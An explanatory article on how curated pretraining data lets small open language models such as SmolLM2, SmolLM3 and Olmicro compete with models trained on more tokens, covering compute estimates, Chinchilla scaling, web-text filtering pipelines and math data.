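# Curated Pretraining Data and the Performance of Small Open Language Models Against Models Trained on More Tokens

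## Background: model size, training tokens and compute

Small language models have roughly 4 billion parameters or fewer, while many of the largest models have hundreds of billions. Data curation means selecting, cleaning, deduplicating, rewriting and weighting text before training a model on it. Several developers have reported that small models trained on carefully curated text score about as well on standard tests as models of similar or larger size trained on much more text. One recent example is Olmicro 2.7B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 30 November 2026. In the results that accompany Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, it roughly ties with Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B after training on less than half as much text. Judging such a result requires some arithmetic about model size, training text and computing power.

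A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a stretch of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in that computation. During pretraining, a developer runs a huge body of text, mostly from the web, through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, so lower is better. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Turning it into an assistant that follows instructions takes further training on other data, so comparisons of pretraining data normally use base models.

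Training token counts include repeated text. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model of the same name on about 11 trillion tokens. This was approximately two epochs (full passes) over the collected text, so the number of unique tokens was closer to half that number.

Developers want small models mostly because running them takes less memory and less computation per token. Both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct*, the page for a version of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model packaged for personal computers, lists 1.3 gigabytes for the compressed weights (the stored parameters) and 1.2 gigabytes for a context of 8,192 tokens, which is small enough for a phone. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the card for the original model, includes writing assistants on mobile devices among the intended uses. Small models also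 suit researchers with little hardware. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro, at 275 million parameters, in about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, the processors used for most AI training.

Curation probably matters more for small models than for larger ones. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that a small model should use its limited capacity for core knowledge and basic abilities rather than for memorising incidental facts, and that small models are also more sensitive to noise in the training text.

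### The compute rule and the Chinchilla ratio

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of 6 by adding the operations in two steps. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, adding four. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, or about $2N$ operations per token.

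For SmolLM2, the rule gives 6 × 1.7 billion parameters × 11 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Ben Allal and colleagues report around 10²³ operations, at a cost of about $250,000 in GPU time.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out a part of the computation that grows with the length of the passage, and its result depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, while most later work includes them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this discrepancy. The choice makes a noticeable difference for small models. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 4.0 billion parameters for Qwen3-4B but 3.6 billion without embeddings, so excluding them lowers the estimated compute by 10%. The rule's estimates are still close to published figures. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives 2.6 × 10²³ operations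 for Olmo 3 7B and 17.3 × 10²³ for Qwen3 8B, and $6ND$ gives 2.5 × 10²³ and 17.3 × 10²³.

Since training compute depends only on the product of parameters and tokens, a developer with a fixed compute budget can either train a larger model or use more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. Developers mostly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

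*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that size should grow faster than the amount of text, partly because they used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each parameter update is) for every run, whatever its length. Losses measured partway through a long schedule are worse than those from a run whose schedule ends at that point, so they underestimated how well shorter runs could perform. To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task.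 They estimated that a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20.2 billion tokens, and the rule of thumb became 20 tokens per parameter.

The ratio follows from a formula that they fitted to the losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having too few tokens. With compute fixed, adding 1% to the parameters means giving up about 1% of the tokens. The best split is where the gain on one penalty exactly cancels the loss on the other, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The fitted exponents are nearly equal. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives

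$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

and the compute budget has dropped out, so the same ratio is best at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and notes that, with $\alpha$ near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires $B$ to be about 2.85 times $A$.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter need not hold for other training data, because $A$ and $B$ were fitted to particular text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

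### Training far past the ratio

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, SmolLM2 would have been trained on 34 billion tokens. It was trained on more than 300 times that many. The same compute, divided according to the rule, would have trained a model of about 31 billion parameters on about 610 billion tokens.

That larger model would presumably have had a lower loss, but it would need about 18 times as much compute to produce each token, and it would not fit on a phone. The Chinchilla calculation leaves out both problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use, or who needs the model to fit in a few gigabytes, does better to fix the size first and then add tokens until scores stop improving or the money runs out. This is called overtraining,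 although it is a deliberate choice and not a mistake.

The developers reported the token counts in the table below. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion for its model family, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives 11.2 trillion. The figure for Olmo 3 7B is the sum of the three stages that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025): up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining (a short stage on specially chosen data) and 50 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. The compute column uses $6ND$, where $N$ is total parameters, and the table includes Chinchilla for scale.

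| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23B | up to 9T | 7,300 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 18T | 12,000 | 1.6 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 11T | 6,500 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 36T | 21,000 | 3.7 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.7B | 5.27T | 2,000 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3B | 11.2T | 3,700 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0B | 36T | 9,000 | 8.6 |
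| Olmo 3 7B | 7B | about 6T | 860 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 5.9 |

These small models were heavily trained. Qwen3-4B used more training compute than Chinchilla, which is more than 17 times its size. SmolLM2 has one fortieth of Chinchilla's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. Even Olmicro 2.7B, the efficient one of the group, was trained on about 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the 2022 rule prescribes, so it is efficient only relative to peers trained on even more tokens per parameter.

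Training on fewer tokens does not always take less compute. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about half as many tokens as SmolLM3 3B, but its training took about a quarter more operations because each token passed through more than twice as many parameters. Olmicro used both fewer tokens than SmolLM3 and less compute, at a little over 40% of SmolLM3's total. The rule for estimating compute appears to hold for Olmicro even though four fifths of its layers are recurrent, since *Olmo Hybrid* gives the same compute for the Olmo Hybrid 7B model, which is built on the same pattern, as for the conventional Olmo 3 7B. The Llama figure understates the total effort because Meta also used the outputs of larger models as training targets.

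The benefit of adding training tokens is limited and depends on where the extra tokens come from. For Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen2.5, the team relaxed its quality threshold to expand a 7-trillion-token dataset to 12 trillion. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that a model trained on the expanded dataset showed no significant improvement. The team used the 7-trillion-token dataset for its larger models and the 12-trillion-token dataset for the smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, which therefore had 24,000 training tokens per parameter.

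### Matching more tokens and matching more parameters

People who praise small models trained on well-curated data often conflate matching a model of the same size that was trained on more tokens with matching a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that matching a larger model is much harder.

Take a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, half of SmolLM3's budget. Set aside the unavoidable part of the loss, $E$, and use 0.35 for both exponents. At 20 tokens per parameter the two remaining penalties are equal, so call each of them 1. By 5.6 trillion tokens the data penalty has shrunk to about 0.20, while the size penalty is still 1, because no amount of text reduces it. The total is 1.20. Now double the compute in two different ways:

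- Doubling the tokens to 11.2 trillion cuts the data penalty to 0.16. The total falls to 1.16, a drop of just under 4%.
- Doubling the parameters to 6 billion cuts the size penalty to 0.78. The total falls to 0.99, a drop of about 18%.

So a model that matches a same-sized rival after training on half as many tokens has overcome a fairly modest handicap, at least when both have trained for so long that additional tokens help little. Matching a model twice its size is more impressive. These numbers are only a guide, because they extend the formula to runs more than ten times as long as any used to fit it. Those earlier runs also all used less than one epoch of data, and loss does not translate neatly into benchmark scores. But the difference between the two handicaps is large enough that the comparison should hold even if the estimates are off by a fair amount.

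The Olmicro result is almost purely an example of the first claim, because the models compared are close in size, at 2.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face makes both claims when it calls SmolLM3 competitive with Qwen3-4B, which is a third larger and was trained on more than three times as many tokens, using over four times the compute.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes Qwen3-1.7B as comparable to Qwen2.5-3B. The smaller model was trained on twice as many tokens, 36 trillion against 18 trillion, and the two runs took similar compute (3.7 and 3.2 × 10²³ operations). According to the formula, doubling the tokens should not have been enough to make up for the smaller number of parameters. Better data is a plausible explanation for the rest of the improvement, because the Qwen team added trillions of synthetic tokens and changed how it chose the data mixture. However, it also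 changed the architecture and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

### Open weights and open data

Anyone can download all the recent models in the table, but only some come with their training data and code. The Qwen and Llama models are open-weight, meaning that their developers release the finished parameters. SmolLM2, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Olmicro are fully open, meaning that their developers also release the training data and code, and often intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Qwen3 has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify it, but its 36 trillion training tokens remain private. The Qwen reports describe the kinds of filtering and synthesis behind the data, whereas Meta describes the Llama 3.2 corpus as "a new mix of publicly available online data", with little more detail.

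Studying curation requires access to the training data, because a researcher with only the weights has to guess how much of the data is code, whether it contains test questions, and how the model would perform if one ingredient were removed. Ettinger and colleagues describe some experiments on open-weight models in which further training with meaningless rewards raised scores about as much as training with correct ones. They name test material hidden in the midtraining data as a possible cause, but nobody outside the developer can check. Ai2 has been more open with Olmicro, releasing 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across five model sizes so that others can see when an ability appears or resume training from a given point with different data.

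The model trained on fewer tokens is usually fully open, while its rival is often only open-weight. In most of the interesting comparisons, outsiders can therefore examine only one model's training recipe, even when the two perform equally well.

### What the benchmarks test

Nearly all the evidence about these models consists of scores on a few public tests. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, and on a test with four options per question, random guessing gets about 25% right.

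- MMLU has multiple-choice questions at the level of school and professional exams in 57 subjects, from astronomy to clinical knowledge.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more emphasis on reasoning.
- ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school tests, in an easy set and a challenge set.
- HellaSwag measures common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a short description of an everyday situation.
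- TriviaQA asks trivia questions with no options, and in its closed-book form the model has to recall the answer with no documents to consult.
- GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
- MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions, which automatic tests then run and check.

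## Filtering web text

Most of the training text for small language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* lists over 300 billion pages. A single two-week crawl collected 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Very little of this is fit to train on. Menus, cookie notices and advertising surround the main text of a typical page, many pages are copies of others, and many more contain only product listings or spam. According to *Recycling the Web* (2025), curation pipelines discard most of the text they start with, sometimes up to 99%.

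The choice of which text to keep has mattered a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public training recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer corpora cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for newer architectures and training methods. Their largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of SmolLM2's compute, so the ratio between these factors could be quite different for full-sized runs.

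### From crawled page to training document

Turning a crawl into a corpus involves extracting the text, identifying its language, applying quality rules, removing duplicates and, in most recent pipelines, scoring the pages with a trained classifier. The order varies, but steps that need little compute tend to come early because they leave less text for the more demanding ones. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, published removal rates for the main steps in processing the 3-trillion-token corpus that Ai2 assembled for its OLMo models. The first Dolma corpus follows the older, mostly rule-based approach. About four fifths of its tokens came from Common Crawl, and the rest from code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, books and Wikipedia.

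Text extraction turns a page's HTML into plain text. Programs such as Resiliparse, which several recent corpora use, try to keep the page's main text and drop the rest. Extraction errors are hard to repair. If the program loses a formula or runs table cells together, every later filter works on the damaged text.

Developers usually identify a page's language with fastText, a text classification library. Its classifiers add up learned weights for the words and word fragments in a text and ignore almost everything about their order, so they can process billions of pages on ordinary processors. Soldaini and colleagues kept pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data. At the same stage, they deleted paragraphs that recurred across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus. This removed about 70% of paragraphs. Together, the two steps reduced the data from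 175.1 terabytes to 27.7 terabytes.

Quality rules are simple tests on the surface of the text. DeepMind's rules for Gopher discard pages that have very few words, too many symbols per word, or bullet points on nearly every line. One of Google's rules for its C4 corpus deletes any paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, which removes most button labels and menu items but keeps most sentences. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they let fluent nonsense through and remove some useful text that looks odd, such as a page of equations.

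Common Crawl revisits many sites, so it contains many duplicates. Soldaini and colleagues first removed pages with a repeated web address (53.2% of documents), then pages with identical text (14.9% of those remaining). After the quality filters, they removed repeated paragraphs. They checked for repeats with a Bloom filter, a compact table of hashes (short numerical fingerprints) that shows whether text has probably occurred before.

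Exact matching misses duplicate articles that differ only in the date. Many newer pipelines therefore add MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping word sequences, runs them through many different hash functions and keeps the lowest value from each function. The fraction of these values that match between two documents estimates the share of word sequences they have in common.

To choose among filters, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of differently filtered text and compared them on eight tests. The C4 punctuation rule alone did better than either the full set of C4 rules or the full set of Gopher rules. The punctuation rule and the Gopher rules together did best, and Dolma uses that combination. Filtering out toxic sentences and removing repeated paragraphs raised scores further. Masking email addresses and phone numbers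 made no difference, which is unsurprising because it changed only about 0.02% of documents.

For the toxicity filters, which did use trained classifiers, a strict setting removed 29% to 35% of the text and generally gave better scores than a permissive setting that removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Soldaini and colleagues chose the permissive setting anyway. Their filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up, and strict filtering would have left them short of their target of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

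OLMo-1B, trained on the finished corpus, was a fairly ordinary model for its time. It averaged 60.3% on the eight tests, against 59.4% for TinyLlama, which had a similar size and token budget, and 66.5% for StableLM 2, whose developer did not disclose its data mixture. Soldaini and colleagues had decided against a learned quality filter, citing arguments from the developers of Gopher and Falcon, but one of their checks suggests that such a filter could have complemented their rules. They sorted the web text into three groups by how closely it resembled Wikipedia, and applying the rules left the proportions of the groups unchanged. The rules removed broken text but barely favored pages that resembled an encyclopedia.

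### Learned quality classifiers

Two open datasets from 2024 did much to make learned classifiers standard. Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, and a large group of universities and companies released DCLM (DataComp for Language Models). In both, the classifier runs on pages that have already gone through text extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication.

Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu in four steps:

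1. A large model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, grades a sample of roughly half a million pages for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. A much smaller classifier learns to predict those grades from the text of the page.
3. The small classifier grades every page in FineWeb, a general web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.
4. Pages with a grade of 3 or higher stay in the dataset, which leaves about 1.3 trillion tokens.

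The small classifier saves compute. At two operations per parameter per token, running a 70-billion-parameter model on all of FineWeb would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 20 times as many as training SmolLM2. Using the large model to grade only half a million pages of a thousand tokens each takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for all of FineWeb.

This saving comes with some loss of accuracy. Ben Allal and colleagues later used the same method to select computer code, training one classifier per programming language. Most of the classifiers reached an F1 score above 0.7 at the threshold of 3. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the classifier's selections that the large model would also select with the share of the large model's selections that the classifier finds. A score a little above 0.7 means the small classifier only roughly reproduces the large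 model's judgement.

DCLM trained a fastText classifier on ungraded text to distinguish ordinary web pages from a reference set chosen for its quality. The reference set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers used to train chat assistants, with high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple language. The classifier scores each page from 0 to 1 for how closely its wording resembles the reference set, and DCLM keeps roughly the top tenth, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

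*RePro* (2025) gives the cut-off score as 0.018112. A cut-off this low can still work for a quality filter because most web pages look very little like the reference set and score close to 0, and the score only has to put pages in a useful order.

The two filters therefore select for different kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier should give a high score to a textbook chapter on cell division. It might give a mediocre score to a chatty forum post about how mortgages work, but that post resembles the text that DCLM's classifier was trained to score highly.

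### The 350-billion-token comparison

Ben Allal and colleagues compared the datasets directly when choosing web text for SmolLM2. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, tokenizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule, each on 350 billion randomly sampled tokens. One was trained only on FineWeb-Edu, one only on DCLM, and two on blends of both. They tested the models on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and PIQA (choosing the better of two ways to do a physical task), as well as on tests already described.

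| Test | FineWeb-Edu | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 41.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Average of the six | 51.6 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 |

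In this experiment, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM have practically identical average scores, and the choice of filter mostly affected which tests improved. FineWeb-Edu leads by 2 points on MMLU and 4 points on ARC, which both consist of exam questions. DCLM leads by 2.2 points on HellaSwag and 3.9 points on CommonsenseQA, which both concern everyday life.

Ben Allal and colleagues chose the blend with 60% FineWeb-Edu, which keeps most of the advantage of each dataset and has the best average score, but the evidence for that exact ratio is weak. The blend with 40% FineWeb-Edu scored below both pure datasets on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA. There is no obvious reason for a mixture to do worse than both of its components, so differences of a point or so are probably noise. OpenBookQA's test set has only 500 questions, which alone gives a score near 40% a standard error of about 2 points. The 4-point differences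 on ARC and CommonsenseQA are more reliable.

The result for MMLU also depends on how the test is run. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for models trained on 200 billion tokens from each dataset, with 39.2% for DCLM and 28.0% for FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu score is barely better than guessing, although the same model beat the DCLM model on OpenBookQA. The models were given five solved examples before each MMLU question. The FineWeb-Edu model may have learned the material but not yet how to answer in the test's format, which a model might learn earlier from DCLM's question-and-answer style of text.

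*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a filter might help on some tests and do little for others. They distinguish two possible benefits of curation, which are acceleration, or reaching the same performance with less data, and advancement, or raising the best performance the model can reach. They argue that if the uncurated data already trains for the target, no curation policy can provide more than acceleration.

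The average web page has little in common with a school exam, so an educational filter may raise scores on exam questions, perhaps partly by favouring text that resembles the tests. The filter should help less with skills that models already learn well from ordinary web text, and it might even harm those skills if it removes the text that builds them.

### Strictness and yield

A training run of 350 billion tokens doesn't have to repeat any text, even from FineWeb-Edu, the smaller dataset, but real training runs are much longer. If a developer used the 60/40 blend for 10 trillion tokens, FineWeb-Edu would have to supply 6 trillion from only 1.3 trillion unique tokens. The model would go through FineWeb-Edu between four and five times, and through DCLM about once. Ben Allal and colleagues tried to keep most of their datasets within four to five epochs, so FineWeb-Edu would already be at that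 limit. At Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the same blend would require almost 17 passes over FineWeb-Edu.

A stricter threshold raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so the best threshold depends on the length of the training run. *Nemotron-CC* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard 90% of their data. It presents a larger web dataset from Nvidia, with 6.3 trillion tokens, including some synthetic text, and tests it on models with 8 billion parameters. In runs of 1 trillion tokens, a high-quality subset beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. The full dataset only matched DCLM on MMLU, but it contained four times as many unique tokens of real text. The extra text was useful in a 15-trillion-token run, in which the dataset supplied 7.2 trillion tokens and the resulting model beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU.

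A developer who needs 5 trillion tokens can be much more selective than one who needs 36 trillion, even if both use the same classifier on the same crawl. When a model does well on fewer tokens, some of the apparent skill in curating its data comes from not having to accept as many low-ranked pages. The Qwen team relaxed the threshold for Qwen2 and gained 5 trillion tokens but saw no significant improvement, which fits this explanation.

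### CuraWeb and the attempt to recover lost pages

In 2026 two projects tried to get more usable text out of the same crawl without lowering its quality. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan argue that the usual practice of applying one quality score at every stage repeats the same bias each time, so the corpus loses specialist material. They built CuraWeb, a 2-trillion-token English corpus, from Common Crawl snapshots covering 2013 to 2024. They measured quality, redundancy and topic separately and used all of these measurements throughout the pipeline.

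| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 184.9 |
| Removing exact duplicates | 41.4 |
| Blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| Quality rules | 34.2 |
| Quality model | 23.3 |
| Removing near-duplicates with MinHash | 8.0 |
| Removing duplicates by meaning | 6.4 |

CuraWeb departs most from older pipelines in its rules step. With conventional thresholds, the rules would have kept only 12.7 billion documents. Li and colleagues measured how often each rule removed text that really was bad, then dropped five rules and loosened three. One loosened rule removes pages with a low proportion of alphabetic characters, which catches garbled text but also mathematics. They lowered its threshold from 80% to 26%. Pages about mathematics, science or code skip the rules and go straight to the quality model.

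That model has 300 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on half a million pages labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, much as Hugging Face had done with Llama. It produces nine quality scores and a topic label instead of a single grade. The pipeline removes any page with a very low score for writing, coherence, completeness or safety. It later uses the scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning to set how often to sample each page.

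Deduplication by meaning compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. It catches pages that MinHash misses, such as thousands of tax calculators that differ only in the state and the rate. The usual method deletes a page once its similarity to another passes a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues checked such matches with GPT-4o and found that 37.5% of the pairs in the highest similarity band were false positives. CuraWeb instead gives each match between 2 and 8 points, depending on the similarity, and removes a page only when its total exceeds 10, so no single match is enough. The share of false positives in the highest band fell to 28%.

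In the final step, the pipeline groups the remaining documents into about 49,000 clusters and gives each document a score

$$s = 0.6q + 0.4d$$

where $q$ is the value of its content and $d$ is its diversity, which is higher for documents in loose clusters far from the others. A document's chance of selection rises steeply with $s$, so the best documents appear more often. Replacing this step with uniform sampling lowered benchmark scores, and so did leaving out deduplication by meaning.

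Li and colleagues then trained identical models on 200 billion tokens from CuraWeb and four other corpora, including Dolma 3, the successor that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The table gives the average over ten tests and five of the individual scores. In WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two nouns a blank in a sentence refers to.

| Corpus | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of ten |
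|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 47.2 | 14.9 | 8.2 | 71.1 | 63.9 | 48.1 |
| DCLM | 39.2 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 46.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 36.3 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| Dolma 3 | 40.6 | 12.1 | 3.8 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 45.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.0 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 44.3 |

CuraWeb led DCLM by 1.82 points at 200 billion tokens and by 1.95 points when Li and colleagues extended both runs to 1 trillion. The longer run is valuable evidence because an advantage from better data could easily have faded as the models trained on more text.

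The average makes the lead look more general than it is. Almost 90% of it comes from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and CuraWeb trails DCLM on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Much as in the SmolLM2 comparison, a filter that favours knowledge raised scores on knowledge tests.

Greater breadth does not explain CuraWeb's lead over DCLM either. Li and colleagues measured how evenly each corpus spreads over 26 broad topics, using entropy, which is higher for a more even spread. DCLM scored slightly higher than CuraWeb, at 4.31 bits against 4.30. FineWeb-Edu is narrower, at 3.73 bits, and three topics make up 48% of its pages. CuraWeb's gains probably come more from its final selection and sampling, which raised the share of pages on science, technology and mathematics from 19% to 34%.

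The size of the models is also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe them as having 3 billion parameters, but the layer dimensions in their appendix imply about 8 billion. If the appendix is right, the experiment still compares the corpora fairly, since every run used the same architecture, but it is weaker evidence about small models.

### Generative Curation

A more radical approach gives the whole job to a language model. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a system in which the model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data. The model either turns the page into training text or discards it, so it replaces the extraction program as well as the rules and classifiers. Most work on synthetic text instead rewrites pages that ordinary extraction has already turned into plain text. *ReScraper*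 (2026), like Liang's system, merges extraction and cleaning into one step.

From the same pool of Common Crawl data, Generative Curation produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. DCLM's classifier keeps about a tenth of the text that reaches it, so switching it off would give at most about ten times as much text. Some of the additional tokens must therefore come from material that DCLM's earlier steps discard, such as pages that fail the rules or passages that the extraction program drops.

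The extra text does not seem to be worse. Liang reports results for models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on two evaluation suites. Models trained on the new data had lower bits per byte than those trained on either baseline, by up to 12.9%. Bits per byte is the loss divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, so it can be used to compare models with different tokenizers. It also shows small improvements that accuracy would miss, which helps when models get many questions wrong. But a 12.9% reduction does not correspond to any particular number of extra correct answers, so this result is hard to compare with CuraWeb's.

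The obvious objection to filtering web text with a language model is the amount of compute required. At around four bytes per token, the November 2026 crawl alone contains about 100 trillion tokens of raw content. Running a 1-billion-parameter model over it once would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the compute used to train SmolLM2, and the archive contains many such crawls.

Liang distils the system into a cascade of three models that need much less compute, made up of a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters, and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT, an older kind of language model that is good at classification. In a cascade, the model that needs the least compute typically handles the easy cases and leaves the harder ones to the others. Liang's cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions about which pages to keep.

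Replacing the large model with a filter that imitates its decisions using less compute lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. A likely reason is that such a filter can process far more of the crawl and so supply more fresh text, although it may also have smoothed out some of the large model's erratic decisions.

Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it. Atlantic-CC is more than three times the size of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM combined. A training run as long as SmolLM3's, at 11.2 trillion tokens, would take less than one pass through the dataset, while one as long as Qwen3's, at 36 trillion, would take a little over two.

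## Adding code and mathematics

A small model learns very little mathematics or programming even from well-filtered web text. Ben Allal and colleagues tested SmolLM2 after its first 6 trillion training tokens, 90% of which came from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. It did about as well as they expected on knowledge and common sense, but it scored only 4.3% on GSM8K and 2.1% on MATH. It scored 11.0% on HumanEval, although the other 10% of its training data was code.

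Mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, according to *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025), and text extraction damages much of it. Web pages store formulas as LaTeX (a typesetting notation), special HTML tags, images or scripts that draw the formula in the browser. Resiliparse and a similar program, Trafilatura, often drop or scramble these formulas. They can also strip the layout from code, which ruins Python in particular because indentation determines what a Python program does.

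Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this damage in *MegaMath*. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model that averaged 11.2% on five mathematics tests and trained it for up to 15 billion more tokens on mathematical web pages. The average rose to 22.0% with ordinary Trafilatura extraction and to 23.8% when they converted the formulas to LaTeX before extraction. Intact formulas helped, but most of the improvement came from training on pages about mathematics.

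### Building FineMath

Ben Allal and colleagues tried the two leading open math datasets before building their own. OpenWebMath has about 12 billion tokens by their count, and the text part of InfiMM-WebMath has 40 billion. The best GSM8K scores were 10% with OpenWebMath and 14% with InfiMM-WebMath. They concluded that both datasets were too small and contained too many advanced academic papers and too few step-by-step solutions.

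They built FineMath in four steps:

1. As with FineWeb-Edu, they trained a small classifier on grades from a Llama model, this time for mathematical content on a 3-point scale. They then listed every web domain with at least ten pages that scored 2 or more, and added domains that appeared at least ten times in either older dataset.
2. They fetched the pages on those domains from Common Crawl and extracted the text again with OpenWebMath's software, which preserves LaTeX. This produced 7.1 billion pages and 6.5 trillion tokens.
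3. A second classifier, trained on new grades from the same Llama model, scored every page on a 5-point scale.
4. They removed near-duplicates with MinHash and discarded pages in other languages.

Searching by domain probably recovers pages that the first classifier would have missed because extraction had already stripped out their formulas.

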